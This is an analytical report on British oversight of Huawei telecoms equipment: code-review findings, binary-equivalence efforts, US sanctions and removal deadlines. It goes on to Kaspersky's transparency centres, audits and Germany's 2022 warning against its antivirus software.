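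For 2020, the Board found that Huawei had fixed every vulnerability that the centre reported, and it praised "sustained progress" on the particular problems it had raised before. But it found "no overall improvement" in the quality of Huawei's software engineering and security, measured against what the NCSC expected. A company can repair each fault that an inspector reports and still produce new ones at the same rate. The Board published much less technical evidence for 2020 than for the two previous years. It gave no comparison like the one of the base stations, so outsiders can't check how it reached the later judgement. The Board and the NCSC also no longer listed Huawei's transformation among the subjects they had discussed with the company that year.

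### Bad code and the question of intent

The NCSC repeated in 2020 that it did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects. But Skadden judged that the 2019 findings bolstered American officials' concerns about Huawei. The two positions are compatible because the NCSC was explaining where the known defects came from. It said that "a range of actors" could exploit them, and it did not rule out a backdoor or exploitation by the Chinese state.

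Its explanation fits the evidence well. The faults were basic, common and spread across many products. Someone who wanted secret access to British networks would not need 304 partial copies of OpenSSL, and would have little reason to rely on flaws in public databases, where criminals and rival intelligence services could find and use them too.

But the hundreds of ordinary mistakes the centre found are weak evidence of whether somebody had also planted a backdoor. Given how Huawei wrote software, the centre would have expected to find hundreds whether or not the equipment contained one, so finding them should hardly change anyone's opinion.

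When reviewers find nothing suspicious in clean, well-organised code, that is some evidence that it contains no backdoor. The same result is weaker evidence when the code is full of duplicated libraries and misleading names. In 2013 Darroch had taken comfort from the innocent explanations for every vulnerability found so far. By 2019 there were hundreds more such explanations, each plausible because Huawei's engineering was so poor.

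A suspicious reviewer could see the command that switched off the fixed access equipment's protections as a useful tool for an intruder who already had some access. The NCSC believed that it resulted from Huawei's poor process for making repairs. This is quite likely right, since engineers often add such switches for testing and forget to remove them, but reviewers could not confirm it from the code alone and would need the records of the change.

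The NCSC expected a supplier to be able to trace each binary to its source code and to the people who wrote that code, but Huawei kept these records badly. In 2019 the NCSC had only "limited confidence" in Huawei's ability to understand what was in a given build or to find the true cause of a fault. The poor record-keeping made an innocent explanation likely and also removed much of the evidence that could have confirmed it. The NCSC belongs to an intelligence agency and may have had other reasons for its view, but it did not publish any.

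### Whether the model was working

In the 2019 and 2020 reports, the NCSC described the discovery of so many defects as a sign of "the model working properly". This view has considerable merit. A team of fewer than 40 people had found faults that Huawei had missed or ignored, and operators had used the findings to protect their networks. The NCSC knew the equipment well enough to tell Huawei how to repair it in an emergency, and did so in one case in 2019. As far as it knew, nobody had exploited that year's vulnerabilities in Britain, although a skilled intruder would have tried to leave no trace. Countries that used the same equipment without such a laboratory had the same defects but knew less about them.

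Sceptics can draw the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. If finding few defects is reassuring and finding many shows that the model works, no result could count against the model. A fairer test is whether the findings made the equipment safer, and by that test the record until 2020 is poor. In 2010 the NCSC first demanded better control of Huawei's code and builds. In 2016 the centre set out many of the remaining faults, but Huawei rejected its findings, and two years later the faults were still present across the company's products. The Board was worried that such a small team had found so much, presumably because a larger one would have found more.

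The NCSC's strategy also relied on Huawei having good engineering, with the centre catching the occasional fault. In 2019 the Board acknowledged that Huawei did not meet "that basic expectation". Inspectors can't fix a bad engineering process, especially when the Board that supervises them has no authority over the supplier's engineering in the rest of the world.

Huawei did repair specific faults once Britain pressed hard on them, and its work on the old circuit boards in 2020 was fast, so the findings did not prove that the equipment could not be made safe. But the NCSC said that directing the repair of individual products was not "a sustainable approach", and Britain would have had to do it again for each new product and each major release. The findings support keeping well-studied equipment in place under close supervision, but they are much harder to reconcile with buying more of it.

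Huawei replied to the findings that it had accepted the criticism, was paying for a transformation and needed time. In 2021 it told the Board that the centre would carry on as before that year, and that it looked forward to the detailed security standards that would follow Britain's new telecommunications law. The NCSC expected to give better assurance in future because of the law's new powers, which would apply to every supplier, and a revised strategy for Huawei. By then ministers had ordered operators to remove the company from their 5G networks, after American sanctions and without input from the Board.

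## Matching the reviewed code to the installed equipment

The centre's findings about Huawei's source code applied to British networks only if Huawei's engineers in China had built the equipment from the same code. The HCSEC Oversight Board wrote in 2019 that proving this had always been part of Britain's strategy. The centre first tried to prove it in 2011, and nine years later it could do so for only some of the products.

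### How to make the match

An inspector who wants to show binary equivalence for one release of a product goes through five steps:

1. Get the complete source code of that release, with the compiler and every other tool, script and setting that the supplier used to build it.
2. Set up a clean computer that reproduces the supplier's build environment, including the versions of the tools and the folders where the files sit.
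3. Run the build.
4. Compare the result byte by byte with the binary that the supplier released, and confirm that the customer's equipment runs that release.
5. Find the cause of every difference.

Finding the causes of differences between two binaries is hard because even a tiny difference can matter. The backdoor in the Linux code depended on one missing equals sign, which would change only a few bytes in a binary of many megabytes. An inspector therefore cannot rule out a backdoor by finding that two binaries are 99.9 per cent alike.

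Two honest builds of the same code often differ. Suppose a C program has this line, which displays its version:

```
printf("Version 4.2, built on %s at %s\n", __DATE__, __TIME__);
```

The compiler replaces the two names at the end with the date and time at which it runs. If the supplier builds the program on Monday and the inspector builds it on Tuesday, their binaries will differ. The inspector can easily explain the difference, because the differing bytes spell out a date.

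Other differences take longer to trace. Volunteers in the Reproducible Builds project, who try to make free software build identically every time, publish lists of them. In one week of November, Reproducible Builds (2017) recorded programs whose binaries contained the name of the build folder, a random memory address, or data left over in unused memory. A December list from Reproducible Builds (2017) included tools that packed files in no fixed order. Some compilers also produce different instructions from one run to the next, and the inspector then has to show that both versions do the same thing.

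A repeatable build prevents these differences. For Debian, a free operating system based on Linux, Reproducible Builds (2017) divided the work into two parts. The compiler must always give the same output for the same input, and other people must be able to recreate the environment in which it ran. Programmers sort lists of files before packing them and use a fixed date instead of the current time. The inspector can then skip the fifth step and simply check whether the two binaries are identical.

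Reproducible builds are meant to let users check for themselves that a binary came from the published source (Edge, *Reproducible builds*, 2017, reporting a talk by Vagrant Cascadian). To slip in malicious code during the build, an attacker would have to infect or blackmail every developer who repeated it (Lamb, *Reproducible builds*, 2017). Controlled review loses part of this protection because only people whom the supplier admits can repeat the build. In Britain these were mainly the staff of one laboratory, which Huawei owned.

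Huawei's build process was so complex that the Board treated binary equivalence as an interim step, accepting a binary from Banbury that was equivalent to the released one but "not necessarily identical". The NCSC's longer-term aim was a repeatable build for every Huawei product in Britain.

### The missing code

The 2011 attempt failed because the centre did not have all the code. Huawei kept its source code in central repositories that recorded each change. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board, a delivery team at headquarters had been extracting only the code for features that British operators had bought, and sending that to Banbury. The team may have thought this sensible, since the operators had not paid for the other features. But the centre could not rebuild the whole product from part of its code, and its reviewers could not tell what the missing code did.

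The HCSEC Oversight Board was still hopeful in May 2016, calling binary equivalence "a very challenging requirement" but seeing promise in the centre's early work. At the time the problem seemed to be too much code. The Board reported that Huawei sent far more than went into the finished products, and that the centre had written tools to pick out the relevant part. Later reports describe the deliveries as a subset. Both accounts can be true, because a delivery can contain a lot of irrelevant code and still lack files that the product needs. Reviewers could therefore infer little about a delivery's completeness from its size, and needed a successful build to find out.

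In December 2016 Huawei promised to supply the full code and the build environments, and to deliver binary equivalence for all its products. In its next report to the UK National Security Adviser, in July 2017, the Board covered the partial deliveries and Huawei's failure to build a product repeatably, but still concluded that the centre had met its obligations and that Britain had sufficiently mitigated the risks. This is hard to reconcile with the Board's statement a year later that the same two problems limited any assurance it could give.

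Huawei sent all the code again by December 2017, three months ahead of the agreed deadline. The HCSEC Oversight Board recorded that every new package contained more code than before. Two years later the NCSC said only that the full code "appears to have been provided since 2017". So for about its first six years the centre had been reading incomplete source code, at least for some products, including when Darroch and the Board were reassuring ministers.

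The Strategist's *Huawei* (2018), a commentary published in Australia during the country's debate over Huawei's role in its 5G network, concluded that much of the centre's testing might be irrelevant to the products in British use. That conclusion is too strong for the flaws the centre found, because its staff also attacked finished equipment in copies of the operators' networks, and Huawei would hardly have fixed flaws that its products did not have. The conclusion is much stronger where the centre found nothing. If reviewers find no backdoor in a piece of code, an operator learns very little about a binary that may have been built from different code.

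### Four pilot products

Once the code had arrived, the NCSC and the centre picked four products from different parts of Huawei's range for a trial. They also shifted most of the work of making the builds repeatable to Huawei's engineers, while the centre would check the results. This made sense because the engineers knew their own tools and the centre was short of people. The centre had left three new posts unfilled in 2017 because nobody yet knew what skills the work would need.

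Huawei's engineers soon found that their build process was not repeatable and that the same faults affected all four product lines. After much work on both sides, one product, a broadband head end (the operator's equipment to which customers' lines connect), could go from source code to the released binary with a consistent result. In its 2018 report, the Board expected the other three to be ready in the first half of that year and all remaining products by mid-2020.

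By March 2019 little of this had happened. No British operator had been able to install the verified version of the head end, because it depended on versions of other components that their networks did not have. The only Huawei binary that anyone had matched to its source was therefore not running in any British network. For the other pilots, from Huawei's 4G, mobile core and optical transmission lines, Huawei had delivered binaries marked as ready for general release, but the centre had not finished validating any of them. It had only just begun validating the mobile core product and had postponed the optical one until 2019.

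Problems in Huawei's build process caused the delay. As its engineers worked on the pilots, they kept producing unexpected files, and the Board asked the centre to find out why. The centre traced the problem to poor configuration management, the practice of recording and controlling exactly which files, tools and settings go into each build. It found three groups of faults.

Huawei ran its builds on virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. An engineer can create a clean virtual machine for every build, but Huawei's machines often still contained source code and other leftovers from earlier builds. A leftover file can end up in a new binary without appearing in the source code that the reviewers receive.

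Engineers had also installed some tools several times over, or where they weren't needed, and many tools were long out of support. Some compilers gave different output from the same code. Others optimised a program differently depending on the machine's settings, so a build in Banbury could differ from one in Shenzhen unless the centre knew and copied every setting. The centre could not easily recreate many of these environments.

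Huawei's teams used different methods to manage product code, shared platform code and code from outside suppliers. Two components with the same version number could differ significantly. When a product moved to a newer version, some of its components went back to older ones, so a flaw that Huawei had fixed could presumably return.

Such disorder would have helped someone hide an addition made during the build, since one more unexplained difference would not have stood out.

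In 2019 the Board doubted whether there was "any utility in continuing the binary equivalence programme". The centre and the NCSC agreed that Huawei would do better to redesign its build process from scratch. Under the existing process, engineers had to fix each product separately, which the Board judged impractical on any useful scale. In a well-run company, ordinary engineering would produce the link between source and binary without extra work.

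### Eight builds

In 2019 the centre wrote five reports on binary equivalence at the NCSC's request, in addition to the planned evaluations. Although six people resigned that year and the staff fell to 34 at one point, the centre had verified equivalence for eight product builds by the end of the year. For those builds, the NCSC could say with confidence that the centre had inspected the software used in the networks.

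Huawei had also simplified and significantly improved the build process for particular products. But the NCSC could not tell whether Huawei was changing how it worked or only fixing the products that Britain was watching. The NCSC still considered binary equivalence "a bespoke project, rather than a consistent output" of the build process, and had no confidence that Huawei would sustain it. The eight builds were also few compared with that year's 42 product evaluations, although builds and evaluations are not directly comparable.

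Huawei then committed to binary equivalence from December 2020 for every officially released version of the network products it sold in Britain. This was about half a year later than the Board had once expected to finish all the products.

The HCSEC Oversight Board wrote in its 2021 report that during 2020 Huawei had provided products that met the NCSC's test for eight builds, "in line with expectations". It did not say whether these were the same eight as the year before, so the total may have doubled or hardly changed. The Board repeated the December 2020 commitment, but its report covered only the period up to that month and could not show whether Huawei kept it. The Board dropped the phrase about a bespoke project but did not say that Huawei had dealt with the criticism. It also listed configuration management among the subjects it had discussed with Huawei in earlier years but not in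 2020.

### Five versions of one base station

A match holds for only one build of one product. If the supplier gives each customer a different version, the inspector has to repeat both the matching and the source-code review for each version.

In 2019, Britain's four operators were using five versions of the same Huawei 5G base station, and the centre reviewing Huawei's code had to analyse all five. Huawei replied that the versions belonged to a single product line, but its patches were so large that they changed a significant part of the software. Checking that the installed software matched the reviewed source code for these five versions alone would have taken more than half as many builds as the centre had completed by the end of that year.

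Version numbers did little to reduce this work for the reviewers. By 2016 the centre had noticed that a small step in the version number did not always mean a small change in the code, and that successive versions of a product were not always obviously related. So it could not safely read one version closely and then check only the changes. Operators also doubted whether software with similar version numbers was consistent across networks, and the NCSC could not be sure that a flaw Huawei had fixed in one build was gone from another.

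Some of the variety may have come from Huawei's efforts to please its customers. Before releasing a build, it sometimes tested it with the settings an operator planned to use. This made the product more reliable under those settings, but the NCSC warned that it could hide serious faults that would appear when the settings were changed.

The NCSC wanted Huawei to release one version to all British operators and sell the same version widely abroad. Britain could then have used what other countries learned about it. Huawei claimed that its 5G base stations came from a global product line, but the NCSC had no evidence for this, so the centre could not use any foreign analysis of Huawei's products.

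### What a match leaves open

Binary equivalence means that a review of the source, good or bad, also applies to the released product. The Board stated in 2019 that it does not show whether the code is good. Even if the centre had matched the 4G base station's binary perfectly to its source, the duplicated libraries and unsafe memory functions would still have been there.

It also leaves the compiler unexamined. To reproduce Huawei's binaries, the centre needed the tools that Huawei had used, so a compiler rigged like Thompson's would have gone unnoticed. The Reproducible Builds project aims to expose compromised compilers, among other dangers. Its method works when the attacker has tampered with one builder's copy of the compiler and other people rebuild with clean copies, but not when everyone has the same bad copy.

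An inspector can test a compiler for hidden additions if its source code is available. The inspector first compiles that source with an unrelated compiler. This produces a new compiler that should behave like the suspect one, although its binary will differ because another tool made it. The inspector then uses the new compiler to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler matches its source and its build is repeatable, this last binary will be identical to the suspect one. If the two differ and the inspector can find no innocent cause, the suspect compiler contains something that its source does not show. The unrelated compiler can have faults of its own, as long as it does not contain the same backdoor. This test would have been hard to apply to tools as disorderly as Huawei's, since an inspector could not have told a hidden addition from the ordinary variation between builds.

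Even if the compiler can be trusted, the comparison covers only software. The matched binary runs on processors and other chips whose designs are not in the source code. A chip can alter what a program does without changing the binary, so an inspector who doubts the hardware has to examine it as well.

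## Sanctions, replaced chips and the removal of Huawei equipment

American trade controls added a hardware problem to the Banbury centre's software problems. On 16 May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, a register of organisations to which suppliers may not send controlled American goods or technology without a licence. The listing included Huawei UK, which owned the centre, and so covered the centre too. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board, this blocked or delayed some of the testing tools and equipment the centre needed, although the centre still kept to its 2019 evaluation schedule.

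Britain kept its approach at first. On 28 January 2020 the government announced limits on "high risk vendors", suppliers whose equipment it thought posed a heightened risk. Operators could use such equipment only if the NCSC had designed and was overseeing a plan to manage the risk. Huawei was the only supplier with such a plan, and the centre was a fundamental part of it. Parallel Parliament's *UK Telecommunications Debate* (2020) records that when a member asked the minister in Parliament that day whether he agreed with the Board's criticisms of Huawei, the minister replied that Britain could strike the right balance precisely because it had the Board.

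### New parts in familiar equipment

In a July 2020 analysis, the NCSC gave two reasons why the listing did Huawei less damage than it might have. First, American rules generally covered a foreign-made product only if more than 25 per cent of it was American, and Huawei concluded that many of its parts and products fell below that threshold. Second, Huawei had stockpiled the controlled components before the listing, which gave its engineers time to redesign products. In many cases they replaced American components with ones from HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design subsidiary.

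Some of what the centre's staff knew about the old equipment did not apply to the modified products, which they began to analyse in late 2019. Early signs suggested they would need to put more effort and skill into examining hardware to be as confident as before. The Board warned that this might limit the number of products the centre could analyse, and therefore the number that Britain could use. Even so, the NCSC judged in January 2020 that it could manage the changes, at least for access equipment.

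The listing was meant to contain Huawei, but it also worsened an old problem with equipment already in British networks. Much of that equipment ran an ageing operating system, and the Board thought the listing had probably restricted Huawei's access to support for it. This made some of the equipment harder to keep safe.

### The American rule of May 2020

On 15 May 2020 the US Commerce Department extended its controls to certain goods made outside the United States if they were going to Huawei or its listed affiliates. The law firm Covington described the change in *Commerce Department Amends Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule, Further Restricting Transfers to Huawei* (2020). The test became whether the goods came from American technology, software or machinery, rather than how much American content they contained.

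After the 2019 listing, a factory outside China could normally still make and deliver a chip designed by HiSilicon in China if it contained no American parts. Under the 2020 rule, the factory needed an American licence if its machines were products of controlled American technology. Such machines and design tools were so common that the NCSC could not see how any supplier could lawfully make a Huawei-designed chip. The rule also applied to designs Huawei had already finished, unless manufacture had begun before 15 May.

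The rule also covered items that Huawei itself made with controlled American technology or software, and the NCSC understood this to restrict transfers within Huawei. Because the centre belonged to a listed Huawei company, headquarters could apparently no longer send it the affected equipment, designs or binaries without a US licence. Huawei was still willing to submit its products and Britain still wanted to inspect them, but the NCSC concluded that its strategy for managing the risk was "not viable" while the restriction lasted.

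### Why the NCSC distrusted the redesigned products

The NCSC could fix the centre's legal position and was already working with Huawei to move it into a separate company. The harder problem was what the centre would then have to examine. The NCSC saw four ways Huawei might keep supplying Britain.

Huawei could have broken the American rule, but the company said it would not, and Britain would not have accepted a breach. The United States might also have responded with a harsher order that stopped Huawei from supporting equipment already in use. The American government could have relaxed the sanctions, but the NCSC thought this unlikely.

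Huawei could also replace its own processors with general-purpose ones from other companies. Engineers normally choose the processor at the start of a design, and the NCSC called fitting new components into old designs "fraught with risk". Given Huawei's record in software engineering, the NCSC had no confidence that the company could do this and keep its products secure. The NCSC also expected that the United States could easily change the rule to block this route.

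That left chips made with design tools and factory machines that were largely independent of American technology. The NCSC called producing them "a truly Herculean task" that would normally take decades. Even if Huawei managed it quickly, the new tools would be untested and built in a hurry, so the centre would have to examine them as well as the equipment. It could not do that and keep up its existing number of evaluations, and specialists were too scarce for it to expand enough. Even with enough people, it might never gain confidence in the tools, because no mature tools of this kind existed. An inspector can use a second compiler to check the first for Thompson's trick, but there was no second chip industry without American technology for the centre to compare with Huawei's.

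The NCSC concluded that gaining confidence in the new equipment would be extremely hard and "may be impossible".

### What operators could keep

The NCSC would have advised against using any of the redesigned equipment if security had been the only consideration. But British mobile operators had only three major suppliers of access equipment, Ericsson, Nokia and Huawei, and fixed-line operators had only Nokia and Huawei. Without Huawei, the national fibre networks would have depended on one company until another could grow. The NCSC therefore told operators not to use redesigned 5G equipment, but was willing to consider redesigned fibre equipment for a short transition. It warned them that the centre might fail to gain enough assurance in the fibre products too, which would delay their installation.

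The NCSC's strategy still covered equipment made to the old designs, including 5G equipment that operators had installed or were about to install. The NCSC considered removing all Huawei equipment from British networks but rejected the idea. It thought that replacing so much in a short time would be "perilous" and would leave operators almost unable to improve their defences against other attackers, who it believed posed the most significant risks.

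Ministers announced their decision on 14 July 2020. Operators had to stop buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and remove what they already had from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The NCSC's analysis explains the ban on buying well, but it contains no argument for removing 5G equipment of the old designs, which the centre could still review, so the removal order needed some further reason. The order does not conflict with the analysis, since seven years is hardly the short period that the NCSC had warned against.

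### A new company for the centre

A few days later Oliver Dowden, the culture secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the centre would continue. He said it was legally part of Huawei, an arrangement meant to protect the company's intellectual property. He saw no reason to think Huawei would stop paying for it, according to the technology news site Verdict.

On 1 November 2020 Huawei transferred the centre to Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, a company that existed only to hold it and was not on the Entity List. The HCSEC Oversight Board described the transfer as "the only option to sustain" the centre's work. Huawei's Chinese parent company still owned the centre indirectly, and the controls on the centre's independence stayed the same.

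In 2013 the Intelligence and Security Committee wanted ministers to move the centre's staff to GCHQ, but Darroch advised against it. If the staff had moved, the US listing six years later would probably not have affected their work. The transfer to the new company solved only the problem of delivery, and only for as long as the United States left that company off its list. Huawei still had to redesign its chips, and the centre still lacked the capacity to examine them all.

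### The legal deadlines

The UK government could not order operators to remove Huawei equipment until the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 gave it that power late that year. By February 2022, when ministers began consulting on such an order, operators had already started to remove Huawei from their 5G networks, according to SCL's *UK government consults on legal direction to restrict Huawei* (2022). On 13 October 2022 the government sent a legally binding direction to 35 operators. The UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022) lists the requirements.

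| Date | What operators had to do |
|---|---|
| At once | Install no new Huawei equipment in 5G networks |
| At once | Install no Huawei equipment affected by American sanctions in full-fibre networks |
| 28 January 2023 | Remove Huawei equipment from sites significant to national security |
| 31 October 2023 | Limit Huawei to 35 per cent of the full-fibre access network |
| 31 December 2023 | Remove Huawei equipment from the network core |
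| End of 2027 | Remove Huawei equipment from 5G networks |

The government had originally set deadlines of January 2023 for the removal from the core and July 2023 for the fibre limit. It postponed both because the pandemic and supply shortages had delayed a small number of operators, who might otherwise have had to cut off customers. It still expected most operators to meet the earlier dates. The direction made no exception for the redesigned fibre equipment that the NCSC had been ready to consider in 2020.

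As of October 2026, the final deadline is more than a year away, so an operator may still lawfully have Huawei equipment in its 5G network. The list contains the 35 per cent limit for full-fibre networks but no date for removing Huawei equipment from them, so some can stay in British networks after 2027.

### Findings, sanctions and politics

The order of events suggests that the sanctions were the deciding factor in the removal of Huawei's equipment. When ministers gave Huawei a limited role in January 2020, they already had the Board's severe reports of 2018 and 2019, and the NCSC knew about the critical flaws that the centre had found in the fixed access equipment. By July the evidence about Huawei's code had changed little, and the main new fact was the American rule. The NCSC gave the rule as its reason for changing its advice, and the UK government gave the same reason for the ban in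 2022.

The findings made the sanctions more damaging to Huawei. Any supplier would have struggled to replace its processors quickly, but the NCSC expected Huawei to do it badly because years of reports had described problems with the company's engineering. With a better record, Huawei might have kept a larger share of the market for new equipment. The findings probably did not cause the ban, but they weakened the case against banning Huawei.

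Huawei's status as a high-risk vendor rested on more than its code. Ministers also took account of potential links between Chinese companies and the Chinese state, according to an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media & Sport*. Reviewers could not have settled that concern by reading source code.

Some observers thought Washington had simply forced the decision, and 5Gradar's *Special Huawei report* presented it that way. The public documents cannot show how much private pressure ministers felt, but the NCSC's published reasoning does include a political forecast. The NCSC thought it highly likely that if Huawei found a way around the rule, the United States would keep changing the rule until it worked. This was reasonable for a technical agency to consider, because an operator that buys a base station needs years of spare parts and repairs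 from the supplier.

Politics better explains the order to remove 5G equipment that operators already had. The nearest technical reason is that a later American measure might stop Huawei from repairing it. The NCSC did worry about this, but its remedy was to create the ability to maintain the equipment in Britain.

### The end of the Oversight Board

In its 2021 report the Board still called the centre an "essential component" of Britain's strategy, though it expected operators to submit far fewer new products. About two years later it had not published another. Nadine Dorries, then culture secretary, had decided to withhold the next report, according to a Telegraph story cited in City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*. The former Conservative leader Iain Duncan Smith asked why. Work in Banbury was continuing, but Total Telecom could not establish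 whether anyone was still writing the reports (*Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei*).

By April 2025 the government had ended the Board's work. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said it had replaced the Board with "stronger departmental governance arrangements", according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*. Outsiders have little means of judging that claim, because departmental officials need not publish anything comparable to the Board's annual reports, which covered the centre's findings and Huawei's responses.

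In 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that he would break up that department and divide its responsibilities among three others. *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (Markson, 2026) reported in August that ministers had still not confirmed which teams would go where. It is therefore uncertain which department will take over supervising Huawei. The accounts of the Board's closure also do not make clear whether the Banbury laboratory still operates, or who now examines the Huawei equipment that may remain in British fibre networks after 2027.

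## Kaspersky's transparency centres

Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company, has faced worries about Moscow similar to those Huawei has faced about Beijing. In 2017 the United States barred its federal agencies from using the company's software, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Bundesamt warnt vor Nutzung russischer Kaspersky-Software*. Kaspersky has always denied working with the Russian government. It responded with the Global Transparency Initiative, which offered access to its code, storage of some customer data in Switzerland, and outside audits. The first transparency centre opened in Zurich in November 2018.

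### What a visitor can inspect

By 2026 Kaspersky had thirteen centres, in Zurich, Madrid, Rome, Utrecht, Istanbul, Riyadh, Kigali, Kuala Lumpur, Singapore, Seoul, Tokyo, São Paulo and Bogotá. North America has none, because the company closed its centre in Woburn, Massachusetts. National cybersecurity agencies, regulators, and companies that are current or potential customers or partners can apply for a visit. Kaspersky has said that it may later admit academics, journalists and independent security experts.

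Kaspersky can refuse any request that might endanger security. It always refuses intelligence and law-enforcement agencies with a mandate or capability for offensive cyber operations, presumably because they could use what they learned against its customers. This rule also excludes many of the people best able to find a well-hidden backdoor. For example, it would probably have to turn away Britain's NCSC, because the NCSC's parent agency, GCHQ, conducts such operations.

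Kaspersky offers three levels of visit, named after ski slopes. The easiest, the "blue piste", is a general briefing on how the company develops its software and handles data. Staff answer questions and can demonstrate a code review live, and visitors can take part remotely. The most demanding level is a detailed review of the critical parts of the source code. Kaspersky opened its centres in Rome and Utrecht for blue-piste visits only, so not all transparency centres let visitors examine code.

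Visitors who want more than a briefing can ask for a good deal:

- the documents on secure development, including threat analysis and security tests
- the source code of every product that customers run on their own machines
- every version of the company's builds and of its antivirus database updates
- the rules by which the software recognises malware
- the code of the cloud services that receive and store customers' data

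Until July 2023 Kaspersky showed only the code of its main consumer and business products. Visitors can also rebuild the software from its source and check that the result matches the publicly released version. The Banbury laboratory managed this for only some Huawei products. Kaspersky's experts help with the compilation. Visitors who rely on the company's compiler would not detect a compiler backdoor like Thompson's.

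Kaspersky's offer is broad, but it is limited to visits. Visitors come when they choose and look at what interests them, and the company provides the material "for consultation purposes only". The Banbury staff, by contrast, tested Huawei's products throughout the year.

### Visits and findings

In its account of the initiative, Kaspersky does not say how many visits the centres have had or name any government whose specialists have reviewed its code. The government bodies it presents as partners, from Vietnam, India, Indonesia and Thailand, took part in a training programme on assessing software security. When it opened the centres in Rome and Utrecht, the company said that the most popular option since 2018 had been the "blue piste", which is a briefing.

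Visitors' conclusions are also hard to find. In January 2026 Jochen Michels, Kaspersky's head of public affairs in Europe, wrote to Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) to demand that it withdraw a warning about the company. He forwarded the letters to members of parliament in *Kaspersky-Warnung*. They cite audits, certificates and a comparison of vendors, but no finding by a visitor to a centre. A favourable report from another country's agency would have been strong evidence, so its absence suggests that he had none he could quote. The closest he came was citing a decision by Spain's national cryptology centre to list two kinds of Kaspersky product in its highest security category, but he did not link that decision to a visit.

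### Why antivirus software is a hard case

An antivirus program has to inspect whatever is on a computer, including files that other programs cannot open, so it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it has access to the whole device. Criminals release new malware all the time, so the maker has to keep sending new detection rules. Many products also send suspicious files back to the maker for analysis. Kaspersky's products do this through a service called the Kaspersky Security Network if the customer takes part.

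A spy would want the same three things: access to every file, a way to send new instructions, and a channel for getting data out. Suppose one detection rule makes the software report any file that contains a piece of code from a known banking virus, and another makes it report any file that contains the name of a weapons project. The same program applies both rules, and its source code would pass any review. Only the second rule is malicious, and the company can write new rules every day. It therefore matters that Kaspersky shows visitors its rules as well as its code, but they can read only the rules that exist on the day of the visit.

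Customers cannot easily watch for such misuse themselves. Their devices keep a permanent, encrypted connection to Kaspersky's servers that outsiders cannot check, and the BSI saw this as a risk, according to heise online's *Amtlich gewarnt*. Encryption protects customers' files from eavesdroppers, but it also makes it hard for customers to see what is being sent.

Some customers can reduce the exposure. In a comparison of security vendors, testers found that one Kaspersky business product collected little data and let customers switch off its cloud-based checks completely. Switching them off removes much of the outgoing data, but the software keeps its kernel access and still needs updates to be useful.

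### The move to Switzerland and the audits

On 13 November 2018 Kaspersky began processing suspicious files from its European users in two data centres in Zurich. It chose Switzerland for its neutrality and its data protection law. By November 2020 it was doing the same for users in the United States, Canada and several Asian and Pacific countries, and in 2022 it added Latin America and the Middle East.

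The move covered the malicious and suspicious files that users share, but not all of the company's data processing. Kaspersky's certified data centres for files and statistics have included sites in Germany, Singapore, China, Brazil and Russia. Storing a file in Zurich does not stop an engineer in Moscow from opening it, unless the company has blocked access from Moscow.

In 2018 Kaspersky also planned to relocate the assembly of its products, updates and detection rules, and to appoint an independent third party to review the whole operation. This would have addressed the problem more directly, because a malicious rule would have had to pass through a place outside the company's control. Kaspersky's list of the initiative's milestones includes moving the data but not the assembly work, and American officials still described the software in 2024 as developed and supplied from Russia.

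Outside firms have audited Kaspersky regularly since 2019. The main audit is SOC 2, a standard examination in which accountants test a service company's internal controls. Kaspersky's first reports were Type 1, which assess how controls are designed at a given date. Since 2023 it has had Type 2 reports, which assess whether the controls work over a period. The most recent covers August 2025 to July 2026. The auditors examined how Kaspersky develops and releases its antivirus databases for Windows and Unix systems, and concluded that its controls protect the databases against unauthorised changes.

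The audit can only show whether the controls guard against unauthorised changes. The controls should stop a rogue employee from slipping in a rule, but if management approved the rule because the Russian security service had demanded it, the change would be authorised and could pass through every control as designed.

The certification body TÜV Austria has also certified Kaspersky under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The certificate covers how the company transfers and stores suspicious files and statistics, so it concerns the safety of customers' data in Kaspersky's systems. Kaspersky's website lists data centres in Zurich, Frankfurt, Toronto and Moscow as covered by the certificate, but the list Michels gave the BSI includes a second Swiss site and leaves out Moscow. Neither the SOC 2 audit nor the ISO 27001 certification involves searching the source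 code for backdoors.

### The German warning

On 15 March 2022, less than three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the BSI advised users to replace Kaspersky's antivirus products. The BSI (2022) warned that a Russian manufacturer could carry out attacks itself or be forced to do so by the state. Attackers could also spy on the manufacturer without its knowledge, or use it as a tool against its own customers.

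The BSI said antivirus software has such extensive access to a computer that users must be able to trust the maker's reliability, its ability to protect itself and its freedom to act. If they doubt any of these, the software itself becomes a risk. The BSI's warning was advice, not a ban, and it told companies to plan any switch to another product carefully, because turning off protection without a replacement would leave them open to attack.

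The BSI's warning did not allege a flaw in Kaspersky's code. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2022) noted that the BSI had acted without proof of a concrete threat from the products. The security consultancy Secorvo (2022) accepted that antivirus software is ideal for an attack by an intelligence service, but found the advice inconsistent. It argued that the BSI had already warned in February of Russian cyberattacks, and that no intelligence service planning to use Kaspersky would wait for weeks while customers looked for another product. This is a good criticism of the timing, but a late warning can still protect customers against a later attack.

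A higher administrative court upheld the BSI's warning on 28 April 2022 after Kaspersky's German subsidiary challenged it, and the decision could not be appealed (Computer & Automation's *BSI warning about Kaspersky virus protection is legal*). The Federal Constitutional Court then refused to hear the company's complaint because the company had not yet gone through full proceedings in the ordinary courts (Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Nichtannahmebeschluss* (2022)). The earlier rulings were on urgent applications, in which courts make only a summary assessment. By early 2026 Kaspersky had still not started full proceedings.

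Kaspersky instead relied on a new version of the BSI's governing law, which requires the agency to remove a warning after six months unless there are still sufficient indications of danger. Michels argued that there were none, because nearly four years of war had passed without a security incident of the kind the BSI had feared. He also quoted minutes of a BSI leadership meeting in December 2025, at which one official argued that withdrawing the warning would "raise doubts for no reason". According to Michels, the department responsible for the warning had proposed removing it, and the leadership overruled the department. The minutes deserve some caution, because he was quoting selectively from incomplete files to win an argument.

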